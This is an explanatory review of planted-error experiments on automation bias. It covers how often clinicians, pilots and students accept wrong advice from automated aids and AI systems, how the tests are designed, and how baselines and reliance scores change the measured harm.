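# Planted-error tests of automation bias: do clinicians catch wrong AI advice under workload?

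## What automation bias is and how a planted-error test measures it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. In a 2023 experiment, 223 dermatologists rated photographs of skin lesions on a sliding scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. After each rating, they saw an AI system's rating next to their own and could move the slider again. The researchers had deliberately made the AI's rating wrong on five of the 24 photographs. For example, a dermatologist who had correctly marked a lesion as benign would see the AI rate it well towards the malignant end. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports 569 occasions on which a dermatologist began with the correct answer and then saw wrong advice. On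 82 of them, the dermatologist ended with a wrong answer.

The aid in that experiment rated images, but a decision aid is any system that gives a person advice, alerts or drafts to act on, from a cockpit warning system to a language model. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it in medicine. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people treat what the system tells them as a "heuristic replacement" for carefully looking for information and thinking it through themselves. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, in this case the assumption that the system has already checked the information.

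The same definition separates commission errors, which are acting on wrong advice from the aid, from omission errors, which are missing a problem because the aid did not point it out. Prescribing software can lead to both. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) describes an experiment designed to test for them, in which 120 medical students prescribed drugs for nine clinical scenarios with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or no alerts. A student who accepted a false alarm about a safe prescription made a commission error, and one who let a dangerous prescription through because no alert appeared made an omission error. A test that plants only false alarms therefore does not measure omission errors. To measure those, the testers have to silence the aid on a case where it should warn. If an aid rates every image, following a wrong rating counts as a commission error even when the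 result is a missed cancer.

Complacency, a related idea, is checking an automated system less often than its real error rate warrants. It can go on for months without consequence if the aid happens to be right, and it shows in the final decisions only when the aid makes an error that nobody checks. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) says people are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once, and they are at the end of a shift.

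### The steps of a planted-error test

Automation bias is hard to see in ordinary work because nobody knows at the time which outputs are wrong. Testers therefore insert wrong outputs, called planted errors, for which they already know the right answer, and check whether the user catches them. The catch rate is the share of planted errors that the user rejects, corrects or reports.

The testers start by collecting cases with known answers and choosing which of them will carry wrong advice. Küper and colleagues picked their five at random and reversed the AI's verdict. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, instead used the real errors of a classifier that was right 86% of the time. Their 200 participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with its help, and the researchers selected the reviews so that half of the verdicts each participant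 saw were wrong. The classifier therefore performed far worse in the experiment than it would in use.

Participants also need a reason to trust the aid, or the test will measure only their suspicion of it. Küper and colleagues told the dermatologists that the AI was 80% accurate, which was true of the cases they would see. Trust can also come from experience. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the first ten suggestions were all correct and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Starting with good advice is closer to how people get to know a system at work. Küper and colleagues instead shuffled correct and wrong advice from the beginning, so the position of the errors could not drive the result, though a participant who meets a bad error on the first case may discount everything after it.

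The wrong advice has to look like the right advice. In the dermatology experiment, the AI's rating was always 15 to 25 points from one end of the 100-point scale, so participants could not identify errors by how confident the AI seemed.

The user must be able to find evidence against the wrong advice, whether in the image, the chart or a drug reference. Without such evidence, following the aid is not bias. Schemmer and colleagues explain this using random errors, which have no pattern a person could detect. If all of an aid's errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow the aid if it outperforms the person on average, and never follow it otherwise. Judging case by case helps only when something in the case can reveal the error. A test whose planted errors nobody could have found measures little besides the difficulty of the cases.

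At minimum, the test records each participant's decision. A good test also logs verification, which means checking the aid's output against other information. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi measured verification by viewing time in the prescribing experiment and found that participants verified less when the software was assisting them. Such a log lets testers distinguish people who accepted the advice unchecked from people who checked it and still got it wrong, and the two groups need different remedies. Asking participants how much they trust the aid can't replace this log. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study with mostly nurses, participants reported lower trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

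The test ends with a debriefing. Küper and colleagues gave each dermatologist a summary of every AI rating and whether it had been right. Without a debriefing, clinicians might treat patients based on false information about a lesion or a drug. The same applies to a reliance drill, in which an organisation plants errors in AI outputs to see whether its own staff catch them.

### Three baselines

The catch rate alone does not measure how many errors the wrong advice caused, because people also make mistakes without advice. Estimating that requires a baseline condition to compare with performance under wrong advice. Researchers use three baselines, and the choice can substantially change the size of the measured effect.

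Suppose a clinician answers 80 of 100 cases correctly when working alone, 92 with correct advice on every case, and 60 with wrong advice on every case. Wrong advice lowers her score by 20 points compared with no advice and by 32 compared with correct advice. The additional 12 points are the help that a working aid would have given her. Two experiments that use different baselines could therefore report harms of 20 and 32 points from clinicians who behave identically. A hospital deciding whether to introduce an aid would want the 20-point figure, because its clinicians now work without one, while a hospital that already relies on the aid would want the 32-point figure to see how much accuracy drops when the aid fails.

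With the same numbers, an aid can mislead people and still raise their average score. If it is right in nine cases out of ten, the clinician's expected accuracy is about 89%, compared with 80% without it. The aid raises her expected accuracy as long as it is right more than 62.5% of the time.

The remaining baseline is the clinician's own earlier answer. The clinician commits to an answer, sees the advice and answers again, and the testers compare the two answers. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, builds a measurement framework on this design. It measures a person's accuracy on the wrong-advice cases before and after the advice, and the difference between the two. Because the person and the cases stay the same, differences in skill and difficulty don't affect the comparison.

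Difficulty can distort a result even when the testers choose their cases at random. Küper and colleagues published their counts in full:

| AI advice | Dermatologist's first answer | Decisions | Final answer correct | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 2,853 | 2,847 | 6 |
| Correct | Wrong | 1,384 | 139 | 1,245 |
| Wrong | Correct | 569 | 487 | 82 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 | 543 |

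The dermatologists' final answers were correct 70.5% of the time after correct advice and 43.9% of the time after wrong advice, a gap of nearly 27 points. Most of that gap existed before they saw any AI rating, because the photographs randomly selected for wrong advice happened to be harder. Their first answers were right on 67.3% of the cases that would get correct advice and 51.0% of those that would get wrong advice. Compared with those first answers, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 7 points.

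The own-answer baseline has a weakness because committing to an answer changes what people do next. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports this effect in a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. If committing first led the invented clinician to keep half of the correct answers she would otherwise have given up, she would fall from 80 to 70 rather than to 60, and the measured harm would be 10 points. A test with this baseline therefore probably understates the danger when clinicians see the AI's reading together with the case.

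Tests of reliance on AI advice usually present the advice as a separate step after participants have given their own answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used this design. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22, so the recent literature on AI advice provides much less evidence about trained professionals.

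### Agreeing with a wrong aid and being misled by it

People can reach the same wrong answer as an aid without being influenced by it, for example when a case is hard for both. Counting every match with a wrong output as automation bias therefore overstates the bias, sometimes by a lot.

Data from a trial of PulmoFoundation, an AI model that interprets microscope slides of lung tissue, can separate the two. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists read 658 cases both with and without the model's prediction, four weeks apart and in random order. Nobody planted errors in this trial, but the model's own prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of those 120 readings and was correct in 26.

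Guo and colleagues describe this as pathologists adopting the wrong label in 77.5% of cases. But in 81 of the 93 matches, the same pathologist had also been wrong when reading the case without the model, so these matches are poor evidence that the model caused the error. Only the other 12 were switching errors, meaning changes from a correct answer to a wrong one when the model's advice was shown. The 81 are still failures of oversight, since a hospital relying on its pathologists to catch the model's mistakes would have caught 26 of 120.

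Dividing the 12 by all 5,264 readings to get a risk of 0.2% would be just as misleading, because a pathologist can make a switching error only when the model is wrong and the pathologist would have been right. The published counts don't show how many of the 26 correct diagnoses were also correct without the model. Even if all of them were, pathologists lost 12 of 38 correct diagnoses when the model was wrong, which is nearly a third. Some of those 12 may reflect ordinary inconsistency between two readings a month apart, because the trial also recorded 20 readings in which a pathologist lost a correct diagnosis without adopting a wrong prediction.

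The pattern is similar among the dermatologists, who were shown planted AI errors. The AI was wrong on 1,115 occasions. The dermatologists' final answer was wrong on 625 of these, and on 543 of those 625 their first answer had also been wrong.

### The two reliance scores

Schemmer and colleagues turned this reasoning into two scores. Researchers now use them widely enough to compare results, although Raees and Papangelis found each score in fewer than half of the experiments they reviewed. Both scores exclude cases where the person's first answer matches the advice, because the person didn't have to choose between them and so hasn't shown whether they rely on the advice.

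Relative AI reliance is the share of correct advice that people adopt when their own first answer was wrong:

relative AI reliance = (wrong first answer, correct advice, correct final answer) ÷ (all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice)

Relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people resist when their own first answer was right:

relative self-reliance = (correct first answer, wrong advice, correct final answer) ÷ (all cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice)

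Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on each. The dermatologists scored 0.10 (139 of 1,384) on relative AI reliance and 0.856 (487 of 569) on relative self-reliance.

These dermatologists would score very well on a test that plants errors and reports only how many people resisted them, largely because they stuck with their own answers. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they kept their wrong answer nine times in ten, and with the advice their overall accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. Someone who never looked at the aid would get a perfect 1 on relative self-reliance but 0 on relative AI reliance. Liu found the same trade-off in data on art judgments, where the participants who best resisted misleading advice tended to do worse when the AI was correct. A test that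 measures only how often people adopt correct advice would also mislead, because someone who accepts everything would get full marks.

How testers score the answers affects both numbers. Küper and colleagues counted the middle of the slider as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from confidently wrong to undecided got no credit. One who moved from just inside the correct range to undecided counted as misled.

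Physicians in another recent experiment followed far more of the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians dermatology questions and then the answers of a language model that cites its sources. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with physicians correcting 110 wrong answers and abandoning 23 right ones. They adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time when they had been wrong, and rejected wrong advice 64.6% of the time when they had been right.

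The model's errors were natural here too, which makes the second of those figures imprecise. Only 48 of the 736 decisions combined a correct first answer with wrong advice, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 78%. Küper and colleagues planted five errors per person, which gave them 569 such decisions to analyze.

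## Flight-simulator experiments with pilots and students

In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center and the psychologist Linda Skitka began planting errors in simulated flights. Cockpit computers by then handled tasks such as calculating fuel-efficient routes and detecting faults, and the two researchers suspected that crews were also relying on them to notice problems. With colleagues, they programmed simulators so that the automation sometimes failed while the other instruments remained accurate. In some cases the automation did not report a problem, which could lead to omission errors, and in others it gave a false alarm or a wrong recommendation, which could lead to commission errors.

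### Professional pilots and a false engine fire

In an experiment published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The trade magazine Aviation Today reports that the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers programmed the cockpit's alerting display to show a false warning of an engine fire. Before the flights, they had reminded the pilots of five other indicators to look for in a real fire.

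Nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. A written test would have missed the problem, because the pilots knew the right procedure but did not follow it.

When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they also tended to "remember" signs that they would have expected to see but that had not been there, an error known as phantom memory. A pilot with such a memory can sincerely report having confirmed the fire, so an interview after an incident can make it look as if someone checked when nobody did. The false memory might form during the emergency, when the pilot glances at a gauge and sees what the message has led him to expect, or later, when he has to explain himself. It isn't possible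 to tell which from the pilots' accounts alone.

Mosier and colleagues also made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only when they searched the data afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

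The false fire is a single event with no comparison group, so it can't show how much the automation contributed. Some pilots might shut down an engine on any hint of fire, whatever the source. Aviation Today cites a study by other researchers that included a comparison. In that study, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically.

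### Students with and without an aid

To measure the effect of an automated aid directly, the researchers gave the same events to 80 undergraduates, half of whom had the aid. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, her final report to NASA.

Each student watched a screen with four parts. In one, the student used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a symbol for the aircraft. This task was continuous and took the most attention. A map showed the aircraft passing waypoints, and the student had to press a red or blue button at each. A set of gauges occasionally moved into a red zone, and the student had to press one button if a single gauge was affected and another if three were. The fourth part was blank for half of the students and, for the others, displayed messages from the aid that announced each event and recommended a response.

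The eight flights each lasted just over eight minutes and together included 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly. For six events it gave no advice, and for the other six its recommendation contradicted the gauges or the map. Skitka's team had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so the students had no good reason to follow the aid when it contradicted them.

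Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed an average of 0.18, or 3%. Both groups faced identical events, so difficulty can't explain this gap, though it explained most of the gap among the dermatologists. The scoring was lenient, because any response counted as noticing the event, even if the student pressed the wrong button.

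The students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65%. Only one student followed none of them, and 46% followed five or all six. There is no comparison figure for unaided students because they received no directives. A second experiment with 144 students also varied crew size, training and on-screen prompts. The averages were somewhat lower, at 1.85 missed events and 3.25 wrong directives followed.

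The aid nevertheless improved the students' overall performance. The averages break down as follows:

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave correct advice | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Said nothing | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave wrong advice | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The "about 6" is an inference. Skitka does not report how the unaided students did on those six events, but her totals add up only if the students received credit for nearly all of them. The rows are also scored differently: students had to press the correct button on the 88 ordinary events, but any button counted on the unannounced ones. This is probably why the unaided students scored only 82% on the ordinary events and 97% on the unannounced ones.

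With those cautions, students with the aid got about 11 more events right than those without it when the aid was correct and about 6 fewer when it failed, a net gain of about 5. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the journal version of the experiment, emphasizes the losses. Its abstract reports that students without the aid outperformed those who had it. That is true for the events on which the aid failed, but not for the session as a whole.

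Based on the same averages, each correct message raised a student's expected score by about 0.13 events, and each failure lowered it by about 0.52. If students behaved the same way at other error rates, the aid would do more harm than good once it failed on roughly one event in five. In this experiment it failed on 12 in 100. This calculation counts every event equally, but in a real cockpit one missed warning could matter more than a dozen late button presses at waypoints.

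### Why the students followed the aid

The aid was right 94% of the time when it announced events or gave directives, but the students' estimates of its accuracy averaged only about 82%. They still followed most of its wrong directives, so overestimating its accuracy does not explain their errors.

The students' beliefs about the aid's purpose mattered more. Those who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints followed more wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more unannounced events (0.44). Those who thought that it often gave wrong directives followed fewer of them (−0.44). The questionnaire asked how often the aid failed, so this negative correlation means that the more sceptical students did better. Skitka's text describes the result the other way round, as if the students who found the aid most reliable had made the fewest errors. Scepticism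 may not have caused the better performance, because the students answered after the flights, and someone who had caught several wrong directives would probably give a higher estimate of how often the aid failed.

The aid also did not free up attention for other work. Students with the aid did no better on the joystick task than students without it, and they rated the session as equally difficult.

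These results may not apply to professionals, because the students took part for course credit, had two five-minute practice flights, and faced no consequences for mistakes. People with years of training and a licence to lose might be less inclined to follow the aid. However, experienced pilots made the same kind of error with the false engine fire, which is evidence against that possibility.

A larger difference is that the students could check the aid with one glance at a gauge, which the researchers had guaranteed was right. A clinician who doubts an aid may have to read through a long chart, which can contain mistakes. When checking is harder, people probably follow more wrong advice. But following the advice is also more reasonable, so the same rate of agreement with wrong advice is weaker evidence of bias.

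### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

A student who follows a wrong directive might never have looked at the gauge, or she might have seen that it contradicted the aid and decided that the aid was more likely to be right. Making the gauge more prominent could help prevent the first kind of error but would do little to prevent the second.

Skitka tried to separate these explanations with three written scenarios that showed participants the contradictory evidence directly. In the first, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine plane when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Mosier and two other colleagues had used a similar dilemma in a full flight simulation in 1992.

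Each student made this choice 18 times. The stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges was 50%, 80% or 90%, and the nearest airport was either close or far. Skitka scored each decision +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. Across all combinations, a person with no preference would average zero.

The students averaged 0.01. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. Skitka concluded that people do not discount evidence merely because it comes from a gauge. In her view, the students in the simulator acted on the aid's message before looking at anything else, which she calls a "short-circuited analysis".

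Scores averaged zero but clustered around −0.33 and +0.33. One group of students chose the gauges about 12 times out of 18, and another group chose the computer about as often. Some people may therefore favour automated advice even when the alternative is equally easy to see, while others favour the alternative.

The other two scenarios tested whether people simply prefer doing something to doing nothing. In the simulator, the aid's wrong directives always called for an action, while the gauges generally indicated that none was needed. So a student who followed a wrong directive might have been reluctant to ignore any report of a possible problem, whatever its source.

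In the car scenario, 69 students imagined driving home late at night. For half, the car's computer warned of engine trouble while the gauges looked normal, and for the other half, the gauges showed trouble while the computer reported none. In the nuclear scenario, 61 students faced the same kind of conflict over whether to shut down a reactor.

Neither scenario produced an overall preference for the computer (averages of −0.01 and 0.04), but both produced a preference for action. In the nuclear scenario, students followed the computer in about 68% of decisions when it called for a shutdown, and followed the gauges in about 69% when the gauges did. The preference was stronger when failing to shut down could release radiation. Drivers preferred to stop the car in a safe neighbourhood but showed no such preference in a dangerous one.

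Some commission errors in the simulator may therefore have had little to do with automation. The false engine fire is also ambiguous, because the alert indicated a need for action and the other instruments did not. A test can separate reliance on automation from a preference for action by also planting false reassurance, such as an aid that reports a normal result when the evidence shows that action is needed. If people follow false alarms much more often than false reassurance, a preference for action is probably part of the reason.

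The scenarios are weaker evidence about what the simulator students had looked at. Participants read that two sources conflicted and were given each source's reliability as a percentage, so they had nothing left to check. The experiment shows that people can weigh such evidence sensibly once they have it, but it can't show that the simulator students failed to look at their gauges, because the gauges were always on the screen and the researchers did not record where the students looked.

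### Looking without taking it in

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) recorded how engineering students checked an automated aid's diagnoses while supervising a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, the aid proposed a diagnosis. The readings that could confirm or refute it were hidden until the student clicked on them, and each stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers could therefore see which readings a student had opened before accepting the diagnosis.

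These students had much more preparation than Skitka's. They learned the system in a four-and-a-half-hour session and passed a test on its faults. The researchers also warned them that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses.

In the first experiment, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. Seven of those 18 had skipped some of the evidence, which fits Skitka's explanation. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, so the explanation is incomplete.

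Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent the same time as when the aid had been right. Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking straight at.

In the second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it, and six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen, and one knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, four had trouble recalling the readings.

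Three of the four students who misreported the evidence recalled a normal flow of nitrogen, which is what they would have seen if the aid's diagnosis had been right. The actual flow was much lower. This closely resembles the pilots' phantom memories, except that here the researchers knew that the students had opened the true reading moments earlier. The memory had little time to fade, so the students probably made the error while looking at the reading, although they could still have inferred a normal flow from the diagnosis when asked.

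These numbers are small, but they support part of Skitka's conclusion. People seem rarely to discount evidence deliberately, at least when it is clear. There is less support for her remedy of getting people to look at more information, because 16 of the 29 students who followed the wrong diagnosis across the two experiments had already opened everything they needed. For the same reason, a log of which charts or images clinicians opened will overstate how much they checked. Recording how long each item stayed open, or asking straight afterwards what it showed, would give a better measure.

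The second experiment also shows why the number of planted errors per person affects the result. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had already received one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. In this simulation, a wrong repair left the warning light on, so students who followed bad advice soon found out. Skitka's students got feedback only during practice and could keep following wrong directives without finding out, which may partly explain why they followed so many.

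## Experiments with alerts, image readers and other specialised aids

Clinicians can usually check a computer's diagnosis only against their own reading of a heart trace or an X-ray, which may also be wrong. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested how clinicians respond when a tool built for a single medical task gives a wrong answer.

### Diagnostic software

Early diagnostic programs took a patient's findings and suggested diseases that could explain them. In 1999, Friedman and colleagues compared clinicians' diagnoses before and after they consulted such software. According to Goddard's summary in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), clinicians had the correct diagnosis only after the consultation in 12% of cases and only before it in 6%.

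Later studies with similar designs found similar losses. *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses displayed by a clinical diagnostic decision support system* (Berner and colleagues, 2003) tested 70 internal medicine residents with a program called Quick Medical Reference. By Goddard's count, the residents replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 21 of 272 cases, or 8%. The figure was 7% in a 2005 study by Westbrook and 11% in a 2006 study by McKibbon, in which physicians looked up answers in electronic resources they chose themselves.

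These rates look small partly because they count every case, including those the clinician had already answered wrongly before using the aid. Clinicians in Westbrook's study were right in 29% of cases before they used the system and 50% afterwards. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 7% of all cases, which is about a quarter of the cases they had first answered correctly. They also corrected about 40% of their wrong answers.

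The researchers mostly reported these losses in passing, without a comparison group of clinicians who reconsidered the case without the software. Some of the lost answers may therefore be ordinary changes of mind. The rates also depend on how often the software was wrong, so they are a poor measure of how a clinician responds to a wrong suggestion.

### Computer readings of electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, can come with a software interpretation for the physician to read. In 2003, Tsai and colleagues had 30 physicians read ECGs with and without the computer's interpretation. According to Goddard's figures, when the computer had misread the ECG, physicians made errors in 93 of 180 readings (52%) with its interpretation and 78 of 180 (43%) without it. The wrong interpretations led to more errors, but physicians found these ECGs hard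 anyway and would have made most of the errors without the computer.

In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) gave 105 residents the same ECG, and 56 of them also received a wrong computer interpretation. The wrong interpretation had no clear effect on how the residents read the ECG, but 30% of those who received it recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. Even among residents who read the ECG as showing ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, 54% of those with the wrong interpretation recommended the procedure, compared with 25% of those without it.

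One possible explanation is that the computer's agreement made the residents more confident in a mistake they would have made anyway, and so more willing to act on it. Schemmer and colleagues' two reliance scores can't detect this kind of harm because they leave out every case where the person's first answer matches the advice.

### The pooled estimate of 26%

In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) searched several research fields for evidence on how often people follow wrong advice. They retrieved 13,821 papers, of which 74 met their criteria and only four were similar enough to combine. They estimated from those four that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

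Two of the four are the ECG experiments by Tsai and by Southern and Arnsten. In a third, from 1995, Hillson gave participants ten written cases with ECGs, and half of the participants also received computer reports. In the fourth, from 2006, Sowan tested how well nurses detected errors in drug infusions for children when they had computer-generated or handwritten orders. Goddard's thesis gives the counts:

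| Experiment | Wrong decisions with the aid | Wrong decisions without it | Ratio of the two risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson (1995) | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 |
| Tsai (2003) | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 |
| Sowan (2006) | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 |
| Southern and Arnsten (2009) | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 |
| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 1.26 |

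The 26% is a relative increase in errors compared with no advice, from 42 to about 53 per 100 decisions. The 95% confidence interval runs from 11% to 44%.

Two rows in the table have problems. Southern and Arnsten studied 105 residents, but the table lists 210 decisions. The numbers fit if Goddard counted each resident twice, once for the ECG reading (28 wrong with the aid and 20 without) and once for the treatment (17 and 5). Sowan's experiment may not belong in the pool, because the errors were in how the drugs were given, so a nurse who missed one was not necessarily following wrong advice. Neither problem changes the result much. Excluding the nurses and counting each resident once, for the ECG reading, lowers the estimate to about 22%.

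The figure may not apply to other settings. Three of the four experiments used ECGs, one of them only a single trace, and participants without an aid were already wrong in 26% to 70% of decisions. When people are nearly always right on their own, a failing aid can multiply their errors many times over, as it did for Skitka's students. The pooled result is good evidence that a wrong computer reading leads to additional errors on difficult ECGs, but it does not provide a general rate for modern image readers or language models. Four studies are also too few to check for unpublished null results.

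### Missing prompts on mammograms

The ECG experiments tested commission errors. Computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, can also lead to omission errors, because a reader may take the absence of a mark as reassurance. A British trial tested one CAD tool, the R2 ImageChecker, with 50 readers and 180 cases, and found no significant effect on the share of cancers they detected. But the tool missed only about 16 of the cancers, too few to show what readers do when it misses one.

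Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, therefore put together a harder set of 60 cases. Thirty had cancer, and the tool had missed 20 of these, either by marking nothing or by marking the wrong area. The researchers kept the set otherwise similar to the earlier ones so that readers would not notice how much worse the tool performed. Twenty readers from the earlier trial, all active in breast screening, then read the cases with the tool's prompts.

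Readers who saw the tool's prompts recalled only 52% of the cancers for further tests. This surprised the researchers, who could not tell whether the prompts had misled the readers or the cancers were hard to see. They recruited 19 other readers to read the same cases without prompts. This group detected significantly more cancers, and the difference was greatest for those the tool had missed.

The researchers added the second group afterwards, so they could not assign readers at random. The groups had similar experience, but the one with prompts included 12 radiologists and the other six. If radiologists are the stronger readers, this imbalance would have hidden some of the harm.

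The researchers had told the readers to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the prompts, so a reader who did this would have finished searching before seeing them. Some readers either skipped that step or noticed a suspicious area and then dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study with a stronger comparison, in which the same ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the median reader detected 71% without prompts and 39% with them. The readers' eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong, so the prompts seem to have affected how they searched as well as how they judged what they saw. Like Alberdi and colleagues, the researchers deliberately included many more AI errors than a reader would meet at work.

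### Wrong suggestions from a supposed AI

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested an aid that proposed a conclusion, whereas CAD prompts only direct attention to an area. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. They believed the suggested categories came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

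| Radiologists | Correct category after a correct suggestion | Correct category after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study compared wrong suggestions with correct ones, as RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the press release from the journal's publisher, also makes clear. The radiologists did not read the mammograms without suggestions. The 60-point gap for the inexperienced group therefore overstates the harm. If they would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40.

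Without a baseline, it is also impossible to tell whether the aid did more harm than good. Weighted across the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions, the inexperienced group's average accuracy on the last 40 mammograms was about 62%. If their unaided accuracy was lower than that, the aid improved their results even though it was wrong 30% of the time.

Each radiologist saw a given mammogram only once, with either a correct or a wrong suggestion, so differences in difficulty between mammograms could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. The mammograms with wrong suggestions would have to be extraordinarily hard for radiologists who got 80% of the others right to get only 20% of these right unaided. The scoring was also strict, since a radiologist who chose a neighbouring category got no credit, even where both categories lead to the same next step.

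The readers became faster as the session went on. They may have come to rely more on the suggestions or simply got used to unfamiliar software.

### Whether it matters that the advice comes from an AI

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether physicians are misled as easily by a colleague as by an AI. In the experiment, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong for two of them. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half of the experiment's materials attributed it to an AI system called CHEST-AI and the other half to an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. The materials described both as performing on par with experts in the field.

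The label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38 points. These gaps aren't directly comparable with the pooled estimate because the baseline is again correct advice.

The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, yet they followed it just as much. Some of what researchers measure as automation bias is therefore a more general tendency to accept advice. But Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas software can present its answer first and lead them to search for confirmation.

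The researchers also classified physicians as "susceptible" if they accepted both pieces of wrong advice. This group included 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians. Another 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other physicians rejected both. These figures imply that radiologists accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses and the other physicians about 62%. The scoring was lenient, because a physician who rejected the wrong diagnosis and proposed a different wrong one still counted as correct.

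The "susceptible" label is hard to justify with only two wrong diagnoses per person. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of accepting each one, a quarter would accept both and a quarter would reject both by luck. The actual shares are only slightly higher. Some physicians may well be easier to mislead than others, but identifying them would take many more planted errors per person.

### How much experience protects

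In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was correct. The inexperienced radiologists had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *New study AI bias and mammography assessment*. After wrong suggestions, the moderately experienced group scored only five points higher than the inexperienced group. Most of the benefit appeared in the very experienced group, which averaged more than 15 years of experience but had only five members.

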